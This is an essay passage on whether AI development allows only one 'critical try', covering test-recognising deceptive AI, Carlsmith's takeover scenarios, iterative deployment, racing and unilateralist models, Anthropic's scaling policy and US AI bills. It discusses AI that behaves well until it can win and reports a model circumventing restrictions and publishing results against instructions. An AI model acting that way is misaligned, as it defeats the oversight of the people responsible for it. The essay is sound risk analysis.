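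Yudkowsky included this argument in a June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism and restated it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). People often object that AI developers routinely make and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, because a project can fail for good even if nearly every error in it is recoverable. A new shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets only one chance to survive as a business. If a project makes 1,000 errors, each with a 99.9% chance of recovery, the chance of recovering from all of them is only about 37%.

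Yudkowsky also argues that developers have to learn from AI systems that could not kill everyone, which makes their tests different from the lethal case. A system that reasons well will know that it could not succeed, so it has a reason to behave even if it would act differently given a real chance. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A patient thief would return the ten dollars every time the lender repeated the test.

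In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can observe good behaviour only in safe situations, but they need it to carry over to the dangerous ones.

### Three projects that failed

Engineers built Viking 1 to accept new software by radio because NASA could not send anyone to repair it after it landed on Mars in 1976. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another instruction. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism does not make a distant machine accessible, since engineers can't fix the machine if the mechanism itself fails. Plans to correct a misbehaving AI have the same weakness if the AI can interfere with them. But Viking 1 had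 already worked on Mars for more than six years, so its loss doesn't show that repair mechanisms are useless.

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing and an almost perfect knowledge of the relevant physics, but nobody could reproduce eleven months of weightless flight on Earth. The loss is Yudkowsky's best example for the claim that a real attempt can differ from every test in some way that matters.

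Yudkowsky himself writes that space probes succeed more often than not, although engineers build each one for a new mission, so the Mars Observer example doesn't show that first attempts usually fail. He is much more pessimistic about superintelligence mainly because he thinks developers understand AI far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft. Losing Mars Observer was also a disaster only for the people who had staked years of work on it, and NASA could send other probes.

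The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. It did not cover the Ardennes forest. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly enough to win. The French did not have time to correct their mistake, even though they had experience from an earlier war, the invaders arrived one battalion after another, and losing one battle need not have lost the war.

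Of the three cases, this one most resembles the danger Yudkowsky fears, because the French faced an opponent who was looking for gaps in their plan. However, as one reader of his post pointed out, the German attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. The French also had a warning from tests they could survive. Some of their own war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, but commanders ignored the results.

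All three cases are failures that Yudkowsky picked out. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as an example of a complex project that worked the first time, because engineers had learned enough from similar but less dangerous work. He also points out that every sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisonous. A try is critical because of how bad failure would be, so it can be critical even when failure is very unlikely.

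### Does enough carry over?

Christiano replied to the 2022 list that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that developers have to get the first critical try right with the claim that they can't learn anything about controlling AI from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, added that AI systems might start trying to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and study the problem.

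Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier attempts. He writes that NASA would have failed much sooner without its experience, but that before Mars Observer "humanity had not learned enough". In the forum comments below his post, a defender imagines someone who asks whether this month's painting sales will cover the rent and is told only that selling paintings brings in money.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the dispute is then about how much transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that nothing in the post helps measure this. Marks agreed. He expects some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each new level of capability, and thinks work on weaker systems can change that chance substantially. How much it changes depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely the next systems resemble the weaker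 ones.

Suppose people think an AI system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, where a dangerous system is one that would take over if it could. A safe system passes every test. Some dangerous systems recognise every test and pass too, while the rest have a 50% chance of failing each test. The table shows the chance that a system is dangerous after it has passed all its tests.

| Share of dangerous systems that recognise tests | After 1 test | After 10 tests | After unlimited tests |
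|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 35% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 43% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

After about ten tests, more tests of the same kind add almost nothing. The remaining risk depends on what share of dangerous systems can tell a test from a real opportunity, and developers can't learn that share from passed tests. Testing removes nearly all the danger if the share is 1%, but almost none if it is close to 100%. Developers can do better only by making their tests harder to recognise or by examining how a system works inside as well as how it behaves.

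The good behaviour of today's models is therefore open to both interpretations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how much we can infer from the niceness of current systems about future ones that vastly outnumber and outthink people.

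Christiano is confident in experiments but not optimistic. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals run the world as humans do now, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He puts the risk over the same three years at a coin flip if developers go as fast as possible.

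The following week he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. Christiano expects better training methods to help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution while progress accelerates. So he can be right that people learn from weaker systems and still expect those lessons to become insufficient.

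### Could people avoid critical tries?

Some extinction threats allow more than one attempt to prevent them. If astronomers see an asteroid coming years ahead, people can launch a mission to deflect it, then launch another if the first fails. With AI, a failed attempt could prevent any further attempts, because a hostile superintelligence would stop people from building a better one.

Carlsmith looks for the first point at which AI systems could disempower everyone if they tried. He calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage and describes four ways AI systems might have it.

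| What would be enough for a takeover | Can people avoid getting into this position? |
|---|---|
| One AI system acts alone | Plausibly, if nobody lets any single system become too powerful compared with the rest of the world |
| Several systems coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Many systems seek power within a short time, without coordinating | Harder still, because keeping the systems from communicating is not enough |
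| Many systems seek power over a long time, without coordinating | Easier than the short version, because people have more time to correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over. But they may do this by relying on other systems, for instance to defend computer networks or supervise work that humans can't follow, and those systems may be strong enough to take over together. People could keep them from communicating secretly, or rely more on simpler tools without goals of their own, but Carlsmith doubts that this would hold back highly superintelligent systems for long.

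Systems that never communicate could still act at the same time. A war might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one system's open rebellion might prompt the rest to join. Suppose each of ten systems has a 5% chance of going rogue in a given month, and people can contain up to three at a time. If the systems fail independently, the chance that four or more go rogue is about 0.1%. If they share a flaw that sets them all off together, that chance is 5%. An economy that runs on copies of a few models would be closer to the second case.

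There may also be no single model that first gains a decisive advantage. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, which may rise gradually from one model to the next. Whether people get a warning then depends on how patient the AI systems are. Suppose there are ten successive models, whose chances of a successful takeover are 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and each has a one in ten chance of trying. If any model tries, the first attempt fails slightly more than half the time, and people can learn from it. If no model tries until its chance of success is at least 80%, the first attempt fails only about one time in nine, even though the models improve just as gradually.

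Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, expects several critical tries because each generation of AI will help build the next. If each try independently had a one in three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 56% after two tries and 70% after three. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race ahead with their current plans. His overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on rules that reduce the danger.

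He treats being "first" as a matter of degree. Flying a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely to the space station is barely a first try, whereas launching the first rocket to reach orbit was a first try in almost every respect. Developers can therefore make an attempt less of a first by testing an AI system in very realistic conditions and preventing it from noticing the test. They can make it less critical by adding independent safeguards and monitoring, which limit the damage if the system turns out to be hostile. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in research on the inner workings of AI, which might expose a dangerous plan before anyone has to rely on the system's good intentions.

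### AI as a continuous process

Some people reject the idea of a decisive attempt altogether. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early March 2025, OpenAI writes that it used to expect a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

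OpenAI argues that the cautious approach depends on whether progress is continuous or comes in one jump. If it comes in one jump, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they appear, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and seeing what goes wrong, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

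Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought this subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a researcher at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that OpenAI had not made clear what "continuous" meant and that its plan for superintelligence relied on unproven assumptions.

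Gradual progress can still cross a hidden threshold, and small steps help only if people get a warning and are willing to stop. OpenAI's position allows for this, since it acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and asks whether the whole field should slow down as AI comes closer to improving itself.

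OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some evidence for both sides. It describes a model that works alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions and took other unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor.

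This is how iterative deployment should work. But OpenAI also concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, and Yudkowsky makes the same point about Mars Observer. The model had published a technique on a public website after OpenAI told it to share its results only internally. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, other people had already seen the technique and went on to use it.

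Developers can correct a model in this way only if they can suspend it, and they may lose that ability. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, a rival could steal a powerful system and race ahead, and the original developers would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Like Viking 1's operators, they would have lost their means of correcting the problem.

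The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further than OpenAI. They expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being independent agents with their own goals. They call superintelligence, as usually conceived, "incoherent", and in a later essay they argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects. According to Aalborg University's summary for students, they think the effects of AI will unfold over decades and existing institutions can keep humans in control. On this view, there is no critical try to prepare for, and governments should focus on resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover.

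Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to adopt them. Rapid technical progress does not refute their view, since hospitals and factories may still take decades to change. But a takeover would not have to wait for those changes. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it. The slow spread of AI through the economy is a good reason to expect gradual economic effects, but it does not rule out such a system. The comparison between AI and electricity already looks weaker for OpenAI's long-running model, which disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and also looked for ways around the limits its developers had set.

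### Decline without a decisive moment

Yudkowsky and many of his critics picture the catastrophe as a takeover, which people could in principle recognise as an event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view of AI risk. She finds it in Toby Ord's work, since he reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for one decisive event and excludes harms that are disastrous only when added together. She contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Together these harms weaken governments, markets and public trust until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse.

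Suppose a society can withstand any shock smaller than 100, and AI lowers that limit by one point each year. One shock arrives every year and is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 100. The chance of collapse is 1% in the first year and 10% in the tenth. The cumulative risk is 43% after ten years and 90% after twenty. A shock of 95 would do no lasting harm in the first year but would destroy the society in the tenth.

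A shock triggers the collapse in this example, but it is not a critical try, because nobody attempted anything and a shock of the same size would have been survivable earlier. Refusing to build one especially dangerous system would not help much. But repairing the damage as fast as it occurred from the second year onwards would keep the yearly risk at 1% and the cumulative risk after twenty years at 18%.

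*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a decline that might not need a trigger. People hand increasingly important decisions to AI systems and gradually lose the means of taking them back. They might remain alive and even prosperous while having no real influence over the future. The paper stresses that delegation alone does not amount to this, because the loss has to be permanent and people who delegate may keep the right to overrule the systems and the ability to replace them.

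A diffuse decline can become irreversible without any identifiable critical try. Suppose taking back control would cost 1% of a year's national income today, the cost grows by 10% a year, and voters will pay no more than 20%. After about 31 years, the cost exceeds what voters will pay. No one takes a decisive step that year, and people may not notice that they have passed the point of no return unless they try to take back control.

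The hardest part of this argument is showing that the loss of control would be permanent. Voters who refuse to pay 20% of national income in peacetime might pay much more in an emergency, and a later generation might find a cheaper way to do without the systems. A society that has lost control can also regain it unless something prevents it. If AI systems prevent it by resisting human control, the gradual decline has ended in the kind of takeover that Carlsmith describes.

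### What would count as evidence

Years of good behaviour by AI systems would settle little, because both sides could explain it. Christiano and Marks would expect it if safety methods were working, but Yudkowsky would also expect it from dangerous systems that were waiting until they could win. Early, clumsy attempts to deceive developers or escape their control would be more informative, because they would show that some systems are dangerous, but also that dangerous systems reveal themselves while people can still correct them.

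Developers could measure how much transfers by predicting, before they train a new model, how often it will break rules in real use. Accurate forecasts over several generations, especially across large jumps in capability or changes in training methods, would support Christiano and Marks. Yudkowsky's position would become stronger if each jump brought new kinds of failure that nobody had predicted, if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test, or if fixes that worked in tests stopped working in real use.

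Researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when it believes it can succeed, and challenge a second team to find the problem. If such teams nearly always succeeded by examining the model's inner workings, fewer dangerous systems would pass tests by recognising them. Repeated failure would suggest that many dangerous systems could pass this way. Success would be less convincing evidence about models much more capable than those in the experiment.

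Evidence about gradual decline would come from institutions rather than from the models. A hospital or ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week and record what its staff could still do. If these exercises became harder and more expensive each year, people would be losing the ability to take back control, even if no AI system had tried to seize it. If they stayed easy as AI use spread, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in existing institutions would look more reasonable.

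## What does refusal achieve when many actors share the risk?

A Russian roulette player who refuses to play is safe. A company that stops building AI removes only its own share of the danger. If ten companies each independently add 0.1% a year to the risk of disaster, the joint risk is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%

and it falls to 0.9% when one of them withdraws. Over 50 years, that withdrawal lowers the cumulative risk from 39% to 36%. The risk disappears only if all ten stop.

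### What one withdrawal changes

These figures assume that the other nine carry on exactly as before. If one rival follows the example, the fall in risk doubles. If a less careful company takes over the customers and staff, and adds 0.3% a year, the joint risk rises to 1.2%. Let *k* be the number of rivals expected to follow, *q* the chance that a replacement appears, and *r* the yearly risk it would add. Withdrawal then lowers the joint risk by roughly

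0.1% × (1 + *k*) − *qr*

If there is an even chance that an actor who withdraws will be replaced by one with a 0.3% risk, withdrawal increases the total risk unless there is also at least an even chance that one rival will withdraw too.

A company can also bargain by promising to stop if enough others do. If all ten companies promise to stop once five others have agreed, everyone stopping is a stable outcome, but so is nobody stopping. A company that has already left can no longer make this offer, and nobody will bargain with a company that would obviously never leave.

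One developer's withdrawal usually achieves less when the danger comes from a technology that somebody has to invent only once. Suppose each developer working alone would need 50 years on average, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. With ten developers, the first success comes after five years on average, and with nine it comes after about five years and seven months. One withdrawal therefore delays the invention by about seven months on average, which is valuable only if somebody uses the time to make the invention safer.

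### Trading safety for speed

Developers who stay in may also take more risks because they are competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

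A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *se*. But the team wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. No team wants to change its choice when the gain and the cost are equal:

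*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, compares this chance with the chance in races where teams know more.

| Capability (µ) and enmity (*e*) | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
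| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 10, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| µ = 10, *e* = 1 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely with more teams.

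Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Making safety measures public could still help, because a team that could prove it was being careful might reduce the pressure on others to rush. Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows either team's capabilities. If one team commits to complete safety and the other believes it, the other's best level of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The committed team's own chance of a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%. With five teams, the same commitment lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%, and the committed team almost never wins.

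The model leaves out much of a real race, such as teams catching up or learning from small accidents. Assuming high enmity also seems odd if a disaster would kill everyone, including the team that caused it. But even when *e* is only 0.1 and µ is 1, the model gives a 40% risk of disaster for five teams that know only their own capabilities.

### One optimist is enough

Actors who want only the common good can also take too many risks together. If ten of them consider a harmful act, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

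1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more wrong that person is likely to be. If one of the ten people vows never to act, the chance of a mistake is still 61%.

One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

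The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a good plan. If ten countries must all ratify a useful treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails about 65% of the time. Giving everyone a veto over dangerous projects would therefore lead to too little action instead of too much.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or let the group decide. In the example, a majority vote would approve the harmful act only about once in 7,000 times. That figure holds only if the ten make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same study, the majority will be wrong whenever the study is.

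American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The halt lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Their refusal was collective and they had a way to end it, though much less money was at stake than in AI now.

Deferring to the group can also suppress good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, treats this as a concession that history does not support them. Bostrom and colleagues say that successes may be easier to remember than failures,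 and that people in the past may have deferred too much for other reasons. The history of leaks and inventions is also a poor guide to acts that could cause ruin, because no number of earlier successes would make up for one ruinous failure.

### Known and unknown limits

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the common hope that fear of catastrophe will make everyone hold back. In their experiment, 400 students in Germany played in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, everyone lost a large sum.

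In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. In other versions, the loss was equally likely to be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average group total pledged | Average group total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
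|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With an uncertain threshold, the students proposed and pledged more but contributed about half as much as with a known one. The incentives explain the lower contributions. If nine players have given 135 chips towards a known threshold of 150, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. With an uncertain threshold, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return, that chip is worth €0.20 to the player who buys it and €2 to the group. At a price of €1, buying it benefits the group but leaves the buyer €0.80 worse off.

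A separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), also found that every group succeeded when the threshold was known and that uncertainty generally did harm. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg) predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail above it, and its results strongly supported this. With the payoffs in the 2012 experiment, cooperation should fail once the threshold could lie anywhere in a range wider than about 16 chips, and the experiment used a range of 100. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 paper that reviews these experiments, concludes that an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

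The experiments used students who played once for a few euros, and real negotiators, unlike these students, can punish one another. But the results suggest that warnings of an AI catastrophe at some unknown level of capability will not make rivals hold back, even if they all believe the warnings. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so they had more to lose by staying out than by joining. Governments could likewise set a known legal limit on AI development, well short of where they think the danger might begin, and penalise anyone who crosses it.

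### Other people's heads

So far the argument for refusal has depended on how much it lowers the total risk. A separate objection to playing is that the people at risk haven't consented. A person who plays Russian roulette alone may be foolish, but someone who points the revolver at a stranger wrongs that stranger, even if the gun has 6,000 chambers and doesn't fire. On this view, it is wrong for a company to expose people to a risk of death without their agreement, however favourable the expected value.

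This objection also holds if somebody else would build the technology anyway. A hired gunman can't excuse himself by saying that another gunman would have taken the job. A company that thinks it has no right to impose the risk should therefore withdraw, even if a replacement would leave the total risk unchanged. The case is harder if the replacement would be more dangerous, since the people at risk might then prefer the company to stay. But that is for them to decide, and the company has an obvious interest in believing that they want it to stay.

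The usual reply is that every policy imposes some risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and hospitals, power stations and new medicines also endanger people. A strict right not to be put at risk without consent would forbid nearly everything. Refusal also harms people if it delays a cure they are waiting for. Defenders of rights can answer that failing to rescue someone differs from endangering them, but that answer is weaker when a government bans a treatment that patients want and others are willing to provide.

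This reply does not rule out a more moderate right. Pedestrians put up with traffic because the risk to each of them is small, most of them benefit from roads, and they can vote for lower speed limits. A 1% chance that one company's AI kills everyone does not meet any of these conditions very well. With eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 80 million, and most people cannot vote in the country where the company operates.

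Nobody can ask everyone affected by a risk for permission, and if each person had a veto, nothing would go ahead. The practical question is which institution may accept a risk on their behalf. Bostrom and colleagues consider a version of this question for votes on a risky initiative. If two of the three people able to carry it out are in favour, but almost all of the millions it would affect are against, they think it might be morally better to count everyone's vote. A majority vote still doesn't show that the outvoted minority has consented, so it seems reasonable to demand more agreement when the possible loss is larger. Companies can't obtain this agreement by being careful.

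### Anthropic's promise to pause

A dispute in 2026 tested whether one company could bind itself to stop. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment.

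Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

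Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in an accompanying post: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. But the post also contains some evidence that setting an example can influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy, and the ideas behind them helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, rivals copied a promise that had so far required Anthropic to give up little, and nobody knows yet whether they would copy an actual pause.

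Version 3.0 kept two conditional promises to delay a highly capable model. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if every competitor close to having one can make a strong case that its own is safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither covers a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. (The company had revised the policy three more times by late May.)

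Critics saw a broken promise, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. In the race model, a commitment calms rivals only if they believe it, so this loss of trust could make later agreements harder to reach. Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger in a crowded field, where the model suggests that one careful team changes little. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all accept it.

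A company that says it can't stop alone should at least want someone to have the power to stop every company. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and might even make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, the draft weakens Anthropic's best justification for continuing.

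### The power to stop everyone

American lawmakers worked on such a power in the second half of 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a July bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators proposed in September to let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators for binding government standards and for states to keep the right to go further, in a letter published by ARI (2026). It argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

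By early December, three major AI bills were before Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

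The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models inside the companies before the companies used them internally, because a model can be dangerous in its developer's own data centre even if its public release is blocked. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Its power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

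A regulator like this would weaken the unilateralist's curse among American companies. If it wrongly approves a harmful model 10% of the time, the model has a 10% chance of going ahead, compared with 65% when any of ten companies can decide alone. A single institution's errors would also matter more, including wrongly blocking something useful. The companies could no longer say that a domestic rival would take their place.

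Foreign rivals could still offset a national halt, but this would be much harder than offsetting one company's withdrawal. If one of the ten companies leaves, the other nine can restore the original joint risk by each raising its yearly risk by only a ninth. If eight of the ten are American and the law stops them all, the joint risk falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the remaining two would each have to become five times as dangerous to bring it back to 1%.

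## Do people judge ongoing risks differently from single gambles?

Whether governments use such powers depends partly on how seriously voters take the danger, which a comparison with roulette may affect. The comparison could help people notice a risk they overlook because it is small in any one year. It could also make them forget about precautions, which a roulette player doesn't have. Psychologists have studied both kinds of mistake, though mostly with seat belts, bets for money and imaginary storms.

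### Risk per trip and risk per lifetime

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) thought this was because drivers considered one trip at a time. About one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But someone who drives for 50 years makes about 40,000 trips, and over that many trips the chance of death is 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is one in three.

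Slovic and colleagues gave 79 people, mostly students, the risk figures for either one car trip or 40,000. In the one-trip group, 10% expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the 40,000-trip group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the one-trip group and 78% in the 40,000-trip group.

The figures may not account for the whole effect, because Slovic and colleagues also told the first group that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the second that they were "quite important". They also measured intentions, and warned that a favourable attitude might not last through thousands of safe trips. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, reported that about one in seven Americans wore seat belts, despite millions of dollars of advertising.

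An earlier experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence that people neglect rare disasters. Participants ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495 and cost $500 to insure against.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Share who bought insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
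| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Participants insured least against the largest loss, which would have cost them the farm. Someone who faced that risk 50 times without insurance would have almost a 10% chance of losing the farm. Slovic and colleagues report that people bought more insurance against rare threats when they considered a longer period.

Hellman's comparison of 80 years of deterrence to one round of Russian roulette lengthens the period in the same way. It may also work better than a frightening picture alone, because it gives a probability as well as an image. Slovic and colleagues expected gruesome descriptions of accidents to fail unless they made accidents seem more likely.

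However, the lifetime figures included only the danger, not the time spent buckling up. If buckling up takes five seconds, doing it on 40,000 trips takes about 56 hours. That is clearly worth it for a seat belt, but the same omission could mislead people about a closer decision. Someone who adds up 80 years of nuclear risk should also add up 80 years of whatever deterrence achieves. The students who saw the larger figure favoured belts, but nobody had asked them whether they would give up driving.

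### One bet or many

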